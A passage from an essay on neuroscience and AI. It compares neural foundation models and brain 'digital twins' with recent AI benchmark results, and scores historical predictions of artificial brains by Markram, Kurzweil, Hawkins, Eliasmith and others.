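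A second argument in favour is that the models work across animals. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that different brains must therefore share building blocks of activity, as different writers share an alphabet and a grammar. Wang's frozen core worked for mice it had not trained on, which is good evidence for this, at least for mouse vision.

On the other side, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." Others point out that a model can predict well without having found the underlying law. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. The network predicted positions well, but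 when they adapted it to calculate forces, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada found more direct evidence against the models by reversing the usual test and asking how well neurons recorded in monkeys predict a network's units. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, the networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. Neurons from one brain predicted those of another about as well in either direction, so noisy recordings can't be the whole explanation. The networks apparently contain much that the visual cortex doesn't use. The units that did match the brain also predicted human behaviour better than the others.

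Each side is right about a different use of the models. A digital twin explains very little if nobody has analyzed how it works, but Cowley's team turned one into a hypothesis about a circuit. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva similarly argues that researchers can study AI models much as biologists study fruit flies, by changing them and observing what happens, even though nobody built the models to explain the brain.

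### Twins of the human brain

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts the brain activity a scan will record when a person is presented with video, sound and text. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a digital twin of human neural activity. On its cleanest data, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with a group's average response, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. That correlation is low, but the predictions matched the group's average better than most members' own scans did.

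Stanford University plans a more ambitious project. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that the Digital Brain Project will collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years (about 140 hours each) and train a model on it. The project will use powerful MRI scanners and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons through the skull. Private donors are funding the project, and the university has not disclosed the amount.

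These methods can cover the whole human neocortex, which no electrode can. But a cubic millimetre of it contains more than 10,000 neurons, and the scanners measure their combined effect. The Stanford model could become very good at predicting scans without predicting what single cells do, let alone synapses.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a digital twin. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reserves the term for a model of one living person that researchers keep updating with new measurements (The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). A model trained on 100 people would have to be fitted to one of them to qualify. Another group has modelled 6,986 people individually, but each model consists of only 90 brain regions. Personalising the models improved their match with the scans by an average of 12 per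 cent, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*.

### The case that a functional match is arriving anyway

A system could do what the neocortex does without any of this resemblance, so companies may already be building an artificial neocortex without studying the real one. The strongest evidence for this view is how fast scores rose in 2026.

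ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant test because it measures how well a system handles something new. It consists of short games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting a model to the games.

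Other results concern abilities that depend on the neocortex in people. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best model in July 2025 had managed about 5 per cent. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI more persuasive than champion debaters.

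These scores show that a machine can reason at this level without copying the cortex, contrary to an old claim. However, they cover only part of what a neocortex does, and even within research, AI performance is uneven. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

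### The remaining gaps

**Learning from little data.** Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, about 100,000 times fewer. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, objects that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. But children born blind also learn to speak, so vision can't account for most of the difference.

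The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that this gap has narrowed in one respect. After training, a model can now work out many unfamiliar games from a short period of play. Some of the improvement may come from preparation, because developers can practise on public games similar to the private ones in the test. The original training still takes vastly more data than a child receives while growing up.

**Continual learning.** Handling a new cup slightly changes a person's synapses, but a language model's connections normally stay fixed after release. What the model learns during a conversation exists only as text it can refer back to, or as notes that software saves for later. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named the lack of continual learning as a major weakness in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

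Good notes can make up for a surprising amount of this. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day that it scored 62.7 per cent, using different software that relied on OpenAI's own features for managing what is in the model's context. So much of its trouble within a single game was probably with keeping track of the game. The result doesn't show that a model can keep learning new skills for years, as people do, without its developer retraining it.

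**Physical skill.** None of the results above involves a body. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, a model that let robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in. This was an advance in handling new places, but the company acknowledged that the robots made mistakes, and the chores required little dexterity. Most were easier than finding a cup in a bag by touch. The neocortex accounts for only part of the gap between robots and people, because the cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord also contribute to skilled movement.

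**Energy.** A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of processor time for training the largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, roughly 6,000 times the brain's 20-year total, not counting cooling.

The energy comparison with the brain changes once a model has been trained. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Many of those requests would take a person longer than that. Agents that work on a problem for hours use far more, and total demand keeps growing. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, put the largest working AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million brains. Energy use affects cost, but a functional match is defined without it.

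The physical gap looks the widest of the four. The first two gaps are narrowing for tasks on a screen, so a functional match limited to those tasks is much nearer than one that also includes everything people do with their hands.

### Why neither match means the algorithm has been copied

A machine's performance doesn't identify its method. People and calculators get the same answer to a long multiplication by different procedures.

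Similar activity is also weak evidence, because different learning rules can produce similar detectors. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe photographs with as few active units as possible, and its units came to detect edges much as neurons in V1 do. AlexNet's first layer developed similar detectors through backpropagation while learning to name objects. Comparing only the finished detectors with V1 would give little reason to prefer one rule to the other.

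Ordinary networks may already share a large part of the cortical algorithm if the cortex approximates backpropagation. Neither Brain-Score nor an exam can confirm this, because both test a network after it has learned. Researchers would have to give an animal and a network the same experience and compare how individual cells and units change as they learn. The mouse experiment by Francioni and colleagues comes closest to providing the animal data for that comparison. It used eight to ten cells at a time and found separate teaching signals for individual cortical cells.

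## Dated predictions of an artificial brain or neocortex, and how they turned out

Researchers have given dates for artificial brains since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Most of the early ones were about matching what the brain does. The earliest in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that computers would fool 30 per cent of judges in a typed conversation by 2000. Eliasmith, in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, recalls that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. Promises to copy the brain itself mostly came later.

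In the table below, a prediction is met if the thing it describes existed by the predicted date, and missed if it didn't. A prediction with no date or no clear test is too vague to score.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Sense | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer fools 30% of judges in a five-minute conversation | 2000 | Functional match, conversation only | Missed |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1968 | Functional match, chess only | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
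| Most of 67 computer scientists, 1972 | No human-level AI for at least four decades | 2012 | Functional match | Met |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer has the brain's computing power | 2010 | Functional match, hardware only | Met, by his estimate of that power |
| Hugo de Garis, 1995 | An artificial brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | Functional match | Missed |
| Piet Hut, 1997 | Computers may need 100 years to beat people at Go | 2097 | Functional match, Go only | Missed; AlphaGo won in 2016 |
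| Henry Markram, 2009 | A human brain within ten years | 2019 | Tissue copy | Missed |
| Dharmendra Modha, 2009 | A supercomputer can simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time | 2019 | Tissue copy, with simple neurons | Missed |
| Shane Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028 | Functional match | Not yet due |
| Terry Sejnowski, 2010 | First results of reverse engineering "within the decade" are plausible | None of his own | Algorithm copy | Too vague |
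| John Horgan, 2010 | Artificial brains are not imminent | None | Tissue copy | Too vague |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" | 2019 | Functional match | Missed |
| J. Storrs Hall, 2011 | AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Functional match | Missed |
| Paul Werbos, 2012 | Less than a 50% chance of general intelligence at the level of a mouse | 2100 | Algorithm copy | Not yet due |
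| Ray Kurzweil, 2013 | A functioning artificial brain | 2029 | Functional match | Not yet due |
| Chris Eliasmith, 2015 | Human-level intelligence and physical ability | About 2065 | Functional match, by brain-like methods | Not yet due |
| Andrew Ng, by 2016 | Evil killer robots, "maybe in hundreds of years" | None | Functional match | Too vague |
| Neil Jacobstein, 2016 | Engineers will replicate the neocortex | None | Unclear | Too vague |
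| Jeff Hawkins, 2017 and 2019 | Intelligent machines built on cortical principles | 2037 to 2039 | Algorithm copy | Not yet due |

Ten of the 19 predictions are settled. Two were right, seven gave dates that were too early, and Hut's date was too late. All six people or pairs who gave themselves ten years or less missed their dates. Both settled predictions of a tissue copy failed. No prediction of an algorithm copy in the table has reached its date, so there is no direct record for the sense of "artificial neocortex" that matters most to Hawkins.

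Moravec's prediction succeeded only on computing speed. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations a second, and Virginia Tech's System X reached that speed in 2003 for about $5 million, but it could not do what a brain does. De Garis's project in Japan is a more typical case. His hardware could hold about 75 million simple model neurons and was supposed to control a robot kitten, but his funding ran out before it could.

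### What Markram promised and what existed in 2019

Markram said of a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years" at the TED conference in Oxford in July 2009. Blue Brain could then model "tens of thousands" of neurons in a piece of rat neocortex, according to NZ Herald's *Artificial human brain 'ready within 10 years'*. He also said that the model created its own representation of objects when his team stimulated it, and that researchers might one day extract these representations to see how a brain perceives the world.

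The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a model of it would have had to be about 500,000 times as large as one with 30,000 neurons, and a model of the whole brain larger still. In July 2019, Blue Brain's most detailed published model was still the 31,000-neuron piece of rat cortex from 2015. Eliasmith credited the project with a simulation of one million neurons a few years after the talk, which is one neuron for every 16,000 in a human neocortex.

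Markram said what his team *could* do, which depended on money. The European money for the Human Brain Project came only in 2013, and two years later he lost control of the project, which then dropped its central aim of simulating a human brain. That excuses some of the delay. But Blue Brain kept its Swiss funding until 2024 and still didn't deliver the rat brain it had scheduled for 2014 in its own later roadmap, or the human brain it had scheduled for 2023.

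Modha's prediction came closer. According to Sejnowski's account of the dispute between the two men, Modha expected the largest supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. In 2012, seven years early, his group simulated more neurons than a human brain has, using neurons much simpler than Markram's. But the simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. Ten years later, the Fudan University model of 86 billion neurons still took more than a minute to simulate each second.

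### Sejnowski, Horgan and other claims without a firm date

In *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Terry Sejnowski (2010), a pioneer of neural networks at the Salk Institute, wrote that "some" were predicting the first results within the decade, and that this was "becoming increasingly plausible". He gave no date of his own, so his wording gives little reason to include him on lists of failed forecasters, where he often appears. He also said that the simulations by Markram and Modha looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour, because they lacked senses, muscles and subcortical structures. He thought their successors in 2019 would at best resemble "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one".

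He did expect machines that use the brain's principles, such as power grids and cars that learn from streams of sensor data. The deep-learning boom that began in 2012 arguably qualifies if these machines are what he meant by results, but not if he meant a reverse-engineered brain, which nobody has built.

The science writer John Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. He compared the simulations to the imitation aeroplanes, which couldn't fly, that some Melanesian islanders built after foreign troops occupied their islands in the Second World War. He argued that neuroscientists didn't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out. They assumed that the neuron was the brain's basic unit and the spike its basic signal, but the brain might process information at many levels above and below these. They also didn't know how the brain encoded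 information, and the code might keep changing with experience.

Horgan has been right so far about copies of brain tissue, and later simulations have run into the problem he described. His argument was weaker when he used it against the idea that computers would soon surpass people in cognitive power, because machines have since learned to do research mathematics even though nobody has worked out the neural code.

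Jacobstein, who teaches AI at Singularity University in California, made the boldest claim about the neocortex. He told a finance conference that people would replicate it artificially, then do the same with other parts such as the hippocampus, and "eventually" build brains bigger and faster than their own (Business Insider's *We're inching closer to building an 'artificial brain' that can perform work*). He gave no year, so his prediction can't be checked against a date.

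In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked Kurzweil how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029". His reason was a version of cortical uniformity, in which the neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of a module of roughly 100 neurons, and each module learns to recognise a pattern. His test was what the machine could do, although his reasoning sounds like a forecast that the neocortex's algorithm would be copied. He thought the hardest things for a machine would be to be funny and to express love convincingly.

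A computer could pass the Turing test by 2029 without having an artificial neocortex. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, and that model was not built from cortical modules. Kurzweil has agreed to a harder test, with interviews of two hours each. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass as human in these interviews by 2029. Kapor's side of the bet is one of the few sceptical predictions with a firm date and agreed rules. Kurzweil also made a separate and much more demanding prediction, telling O'Keefe that in the 2030s devices the size of blood cells would connect people's neocortices to extra capacity in the cloud.

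### Why Hawkins thought the hard part was done

Hawkins wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that brain research and AI would combine over the next 20 years to produce intelligent machines. In a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, he said this could take less than 20 years if AI researchers took up his ideas. The two 20-year periods end in 2037 and 2039.

He was confident because he thought Numenta had found the main framework and only had to fill in the details. His reasoning depends on the cortex being uniform, which would make a principle found in one region apply to all of them. In 2016 Numenta concluded that every region combines what it senses with information about movement. Each column would therefore need to represent locations on an object.

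Neuroscientists already knew of cells that do this. Grid cells near the hippocampus track an animal's position in a room. A simplified version has three rings of 9, 10 and 11 cells, with one active cell in each. Every step to the right moves the activity one cell along in all three rings. Because the rings have different lengths, the same combination of active cells returns only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 cells can represent 990 positions. Hawkins proposed that columns throughout the neocortex use similar cells to represent positions on a cup, or in a space of ideas.

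A column that tracks its location can predict the next touch, so it can learn from every movement. And if columns vote, the brain doesn't need a separate place to combine touch and vision into a single model, a step that had long puzzled neuroscientists. Someone who believed all this might understandably think that only engineering remained.

But each step relies on the one before it, and the evidence gets weaker with each step. There is some evidence for grid-like activity in the neocortex, but it doesn't show that every column has it. Hawkins's account of abstract thought was much less detailed than his account of cups. He suggested that even logarithms have a reference frame, in which mathematical operations take the place of movements. An engineer would need to know what the coordinates of such a space are and how a column learns them, but Hawkins treated these large questions as details.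 Six years after the interview, Monty's published results covered only the recognition of 77 household objects.

Hawkins can fairly reply that few AI researchers took up the theory, so the condition he set in 2019 was never met and the forecast is untested rather than wrong. He also made a claim in his 2017 article that doesn't depend on a date. Thinking machines, he wrote, can ignore many aspects of biology but must have three features of the neocortex: learning by growing new synapses, sparse representations and learning through movement. Without such features, AI could label images but was "not able to reason, plan, and act in creative ways".

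That claim has held up poorly. Language models, whose connections stay fixed after release, now reason and plan well enough to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Hawkins could answer that a machine isn't truly intelligent until it learns continuously and handles the physical world, where the models are still weak. If so, machines could still meet his 2037 date by a method he had ruled out, which would not support his theory.

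### Eliasmith's fifty-year timetable

Eliasmith, whose group built Spaun, published the most detailed timetable. It covers fifty years and gives the behaviour he expected at each stage, with separate neuron counts for ordinary computers and neuromorphic hardware. The counts assume that capacity doubles every 18 months, so the number of neurons a system can simulate in real time should grow about tenfold every five years. He added that these neurons must belong to a system that interacts with the real world.

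The claims in his text about hardware have done better than those about working brain models:

| Claim | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Neuron counts and hardware** | |
| Neuromorphic systems run millions of neurons in real time by about 2018 | Met. Stanford's Neurogrid and IBM's TrueNorth chip both reached a million in 2014, and IBM soon joined 16 of its chips. |
| They run billions by about 2018 | Missed. Intel announced a machine that can hold 1.15 billion in 2024. |
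| Neuron counts grow tenfold every five years | Ahead of schedule for capacity, but far behind for working brain models. |
| Neuromorphic hardware becomes the standard for artificial agents | Not yet due. Today's agents run mostly on graphics processors and similar chips. |
| **Behaviour** | |
| Human-level intelligence by about 2065 | Not yet due. Progress on screen-based tasks has been faster than a fifty-year schedule needs. |
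| Human-level physical ability by about 2065 | Not yet due. Robots remain well behind people. |

The outcome for the third row depends on what one counts. Neuromorphic capacity grew 2,000-fold, from a million neurons in 2014 to two billion in 2025, whereas Eliasmith's rule of a tenfold increase every five years predicts 160-fold growth. But these figures measure hardware capacity, and his condition was a working system in a real environment. Spaun comes closer to meeting that condition, though its environment is simulated. It had 2.5 million neurons in 2012 and 6.5 million by 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019). The rule would have taken it to about 40 million by 2018. GESDA's *Artificial Cognition*, written after large language models had become prominent, still describes the 2018 version of Spaun as the latest.

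The companies Eliasmith relied on also changed direction. Qualcomm had promised a neuromorphic chip called Zeroth, but later used the name for software that ran on its ordinary phone chips. IBM followed TrueNorth with NorthPole, which runs conventional neural networks without spikes.

Daniela Hill had anticipated some of this in *Future Games*, the commentary published with the timetable, where she argued that building artificial minds would take more than technical equipment and brain-inspired hardware. Eliasmith partly agreed, calling his expectation that researchers would solve the problems of algorithms and integration perhaps the most fragile part of his prediction. His rule shows that he didn't expect the number of neurons alone to be enough. Starting from a million neurons in 2014, it reaches 100 billion, his figure for a human brain, around 2039, more than 25 years before his date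 for human-level ability.

He seems to have been wrong about how progress would come. He thought critics were "probably correct" that mountains of data would not be enough to solve the problems that brains solve. But most of the progress in the behaviour half of the table has come from ordinary networks trained on huge amounts of data. His doubts still look reasonable for physical skill, for which he listed slow actuators and poor touch sensors as obstacles.

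### Cautious forecasts and sceptics

Sceptics have a better record on brain copies than on particular abilities. In 1997 Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, said computers might need a century or longer to beat humans at the game, but they needed 19 years. Hubert Dreyfus did better in the 1960s when he argued that the methods of the time would not extend AI's early successes to harder problems, and the field did stall. Neither prediction was about the neocortex, but both show that sceptical forecasts need checking as much as optimistic ones.

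Most sceptics avoid dates. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu, as saying that evil killer robots might be possible in hundreds or even thousands of years. His forecast is about danger as much as ability, and no one alive can check it. The same review quotes Geoffrey Hinton as refusing to say anything about AI more than five years ahead. In 2023 Hinton changed his mind and predicted, "without much confidence", that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years.

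Werbos worked out an early form of backpropagation in the 1970s and later funded research on brain-like learning at the US National Science Foundation. In 2012 he compared the progress of the previous 40 years with the dozen or so further steps he thought a mouse-level system would need, and put the chance of completing them all by 2100 at somewhat less than half. His estimate covered only the algorithms, not the hardware.

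In the blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028 and, to his credit, gave a 90 per cent range of 2018 to 2036. He also expected computers that perform 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The first machine to reach that speed in the standard supercomputer ranking did so in 2022, and such machines are still rare. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No system combined all of these by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, came close in 2022. His central estimate for human-level AI runs to 2028, and it looks much more likely to prove right for work on a screen than for manual work.

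### What systematic studies found

Armstrong and Sotala tried to assess AI predictions using a database rather than anecdotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these timelines to a single median date, which let them test whether two popular jokes about the field were accurate.

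The study's data didn't support the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did fit the idea that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, since dates in that range were the most common, whichever decade the predictor was writing in. Hawkins's 20 years and Kurzweil's 16 both fit this pattern. The study's most widely repeated finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as old predictions that had already failed.

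The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. That column had 62 predictions that did and 33 others, the same numbers they had given for experts and non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for one prediction but not for another. Both authors accepted the correction.

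Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 by the kind of person who made them. AGI researchers, in this comparison, are people who work specifically on general intelligence:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed a lot. People trying to build general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, so the exact percentages mean little. The preference for 10 to 25 years remained after the correction in every group except "others".

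That preference shows that many people choose a comfortably distant date, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 could still be right. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), instead examined five cases closely, including Dreyfus's criticism and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had expected significant progress from one summer's work. It concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Five famous cases can illustrate these conclusions but can't show how common the errors are.

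### How far selection distorts the record

The 1972 survey in the first table shows that most researchers of that period were less optimistic than the famous predictions suggest. Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and most chose dates that are still in the future or have only recently passed. There are only about a tenth as many well-known individual predictions from before 1980, and most of those were far too early. Armstrong and Sotala's database nevertheless counts the whole survey as one prediction.

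The table of 19 predictions has the same weakness. By 2018 the research group AI Impacts had found around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 19 is under 2 per cent of that number. Adding sceptics and surveys makes the sample less one-sided, but not representative. Reporters quote people who promise something remarkable, and project leaders have to make such promises to get funded.

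Even a complete search would leave a bias, because only predictions whose dates have passed can be scored. A ten-year forecast made in 2009 can be scored now, but a fifty-year forecast made in 2015 can't. The settled predictions therefore come disproportionately from people who expected success soon, and these are the people most likely to have been too early. All six predictions of ten years or less failed, which is a good reason to doubt the next one, particularly if it concerns a tissue copy. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Hawkins's twenty-year forecast or Eliasmith's fifty-year one.

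Surveys show that predictions can also be too late. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that most combined forecasts from earlier surveys put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but that after 2016 most put it between 2040 and 2070. In its own 2019 survey, machine learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2060. None of these dates has passed. But researchers chose later dates just before language models began to improve quickly, and the earlier dates now look more accurate for tasks done on a screen.

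## Why predictions about copying the brain have tended to be too early

Both settled predictions of a tissue copy failed, and so did every settled prediction with a deadline of ten years or less. The record is short enough that this could be bad luck, but critics and some of the forecasters have suggested more specific causes. A good explanation has to fit a known case and show why the predicted dates were too early, not just why they were wrong.

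### Size taken for function

One way to date an artificial brain is to count neurons. The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku had about ten million in 2025, and the human neocortex has about 16 billion:

16 billion ÷ 10 million = 1,600 ≈ 2<sup>10.6</sup>

Modellers would therefore need between ten and eleven doublings of hardware capacity, and Eliasmith assumed that each takes 18 months. Modellers also need recordings to check their models against, and the number of neurons that experimenters can record at once has grown more slowly. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording proposed that this number doubles about every 7.4 years, according to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021).

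| Neurons in human cortex | Doublings | One every 18 months | One every 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 10.6 | 2041 | 2104 |
| 21 billion (GeekWire's figure) | 11.0 | 2042 | 2107 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by more than sixty years. The calculation leaves out learning and behaviour, so none of the four dates accounts for either. The Fugaku model can't learn, and neither could 1,600 copies of it joined together.

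If only the number of neurons matters, the date has already passed. The brain model that Feng and colleagues ran in 2026 has about 16 billion neurons in its cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. IBM's simulations grew even faster. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), IBM's group ran a mouse-scale model in 2007 with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron. By November 2012 the group had reached 530 billion neurons, 16 doublings in under six years, but with only about 260 synapses each. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) made clear in *10¹⁴* that this was not a realistic simulation of a brain.

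Markram based his date on computing power. In *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, published in Scientific American before the EU chose his project, he wrote that the first human brain simulations could run by the end of the decade because supercomputers would then be powerful enough. He expected machines that perform 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second around 2020. The first arrived about two years late, in 2022, but nobody has built the human brain simulation that was supposed to run on it.

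According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil thought a full emulation of the brain would take 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second, but that 10<sup>16</sup> would be enough to match what each brain region does. The supercomputer Fugaku reached about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which is 50 times the lower figure and a twentieth of the higher one, but passing the lower threshold did not produce a machine that worked like a brain.

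Size does matter, though. Markus Diesmann is preparing a simulation on the scale of the human brain for JUPITER, a German supercomputer. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports his argument that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". GPT-3 could do things that the smaller GPT-2 could not, which supports his argument. But OpenAI trained both models, and GPT-3 had more connections for the training to adjust.

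The tests for JUPITER involve no such training. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, project that the machine could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their scaling test used only two populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, connected at random. This is a sensible way to test a computer, but the network would still be random if it were made larger.

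### Frameworks taken for algorithms

A general scheme can make a problem look nearly solved, because the missing parts already have names and places in it. Hawkins's theory is an example for copying the brain's algorithm, and Markram's plan is an example for copying its tissue. In the Scientific American article, Markram accepted that nobody could measure all the brain's connections. He proposed instead to discover the rules by which genes and development produce them, which he called "a far more tractable problem". The simulation would be a framework whose gaps researchers would gradually fill with data.

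Markram's team did assemble such a recipe for one column of a newborn rat's cortex, but he said little about learning. His first models would start at an arbitrary age, without developing as a child does, and the team would still have to build the mechanisms that let them change with experience. In 2026 Feng's group was still leaving those mechanisms out, for lack of biological evidence.

The missing details also affect how much computing a model needs. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, think the largest computers are now roughly powerful enough to model every synapse in a human brain, if the neurons are simple. Adding learning, branching dendrites and synapses that transmit unreliably could require far more computing power than those machines have. Learning can also take months, so a useful model would have to run much faster than real time. Zanichelli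 and colleagues are more optimistic about an intermediate level of detail. They estimate that a human brain model with five compartments per neuron would need a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus.

A framework sometimes provides most of the answer. When James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, they didn't know how it specifies proteins, but other researchers had worked out the code by 1966. They could move quickly because the structure had narrowed the problem to finding which groups of letters stand for which building blocks of a protein. Theories of the cortex haven't yet narrowed the search that much, so forecasters should allow far more time for the details.

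### Progress without an agreed test

Without an agreed definition of success, almost any result can look like progress. In 2008 Markram's team sent a simulated electrical pulse into its model column. Spikes spread between the layers and oscillated, as they do in slices of living tissue, and the activity briefly outlasted the pulse. Markram wrote that the circuit had developed "its own way of representing information", though a sceptic could just as easily have called the activity an echo of the pulse.

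In the same article, Markram described two demanding tests but didn't set a date for either. The "litmus test" would come when his team gave the virtual brain a virtual body, put it in a realistic environment and tried to teach it skills. A model of a newborn's brain would also have to grasp the numbers one, two and three but not higher ones, as he said very young babies do.

*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, recalls that Henry Markram had told a TED audience to expect a talking hologram within ten years. By 2019 he was saying that he had never meant his brain simulation to do much of anything, and that it was a test bed for other scientists' ideas. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay found this circular, because researchers would need very advanced ideas about the brain before they could build the test bed.

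Even the record for size was open to dispute. IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, about 300 times as many as the 1.73 billion that Diesmann's team simulated on Japan's K computer the following year. Yet the K computer run was called "the largest general neuronal network simulation to date" because its model was more sophisticated, according to Quartz's *Why we’re a long way from computers that really work*. IBM's group was aiming for 100 trillion synapses, the target set by the American military research programme that funded it, and could meet that target with a machine that did nothing a brain does.

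The lack of a test is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because a vague goal makes it easier to declare a prediction fulfilled and so, on its own, should reduce the number of recorded failures. It better explains why people kept their early dates than why they chose them. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defends large projects that gather data without a fixed hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but the same uncertainty is a reason not to promise a date.

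### Data without methods

Accumulating measurements of the brain may not be enough to understand it, although some forecasters assumed it would be. Researchers have long known the wiring of a cluster of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythm driving the stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Yet Eve Marder's group still can't fully explain how even some small parts of it work, according to Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain*, which Byrnes quotes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and its composition changes over time. Cobb also describes a 2017 wiring map of a motion-detecting circuit in fruit flies, which didn't settle an old dispute between two models of how such circuits work.

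The microprocessor experiment by Jonas and Kording supports the explanation that methods of analysis are poor, since complete data about the chip didn't reveal how it worked. But nobody has had close to complete data about a neocortex. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* extrapolates from past growth in neural recording and estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain is between two decades and a century away. A copy of the tissue could also work without anyone understanding it, provided its parts were accurate. Poor methods are therefore a good explanation for why the search for the cortical algorithm, as in MICrONS, has been slow, but the main problem for Blue Brain, which tried to copy the tissue, was too little data.

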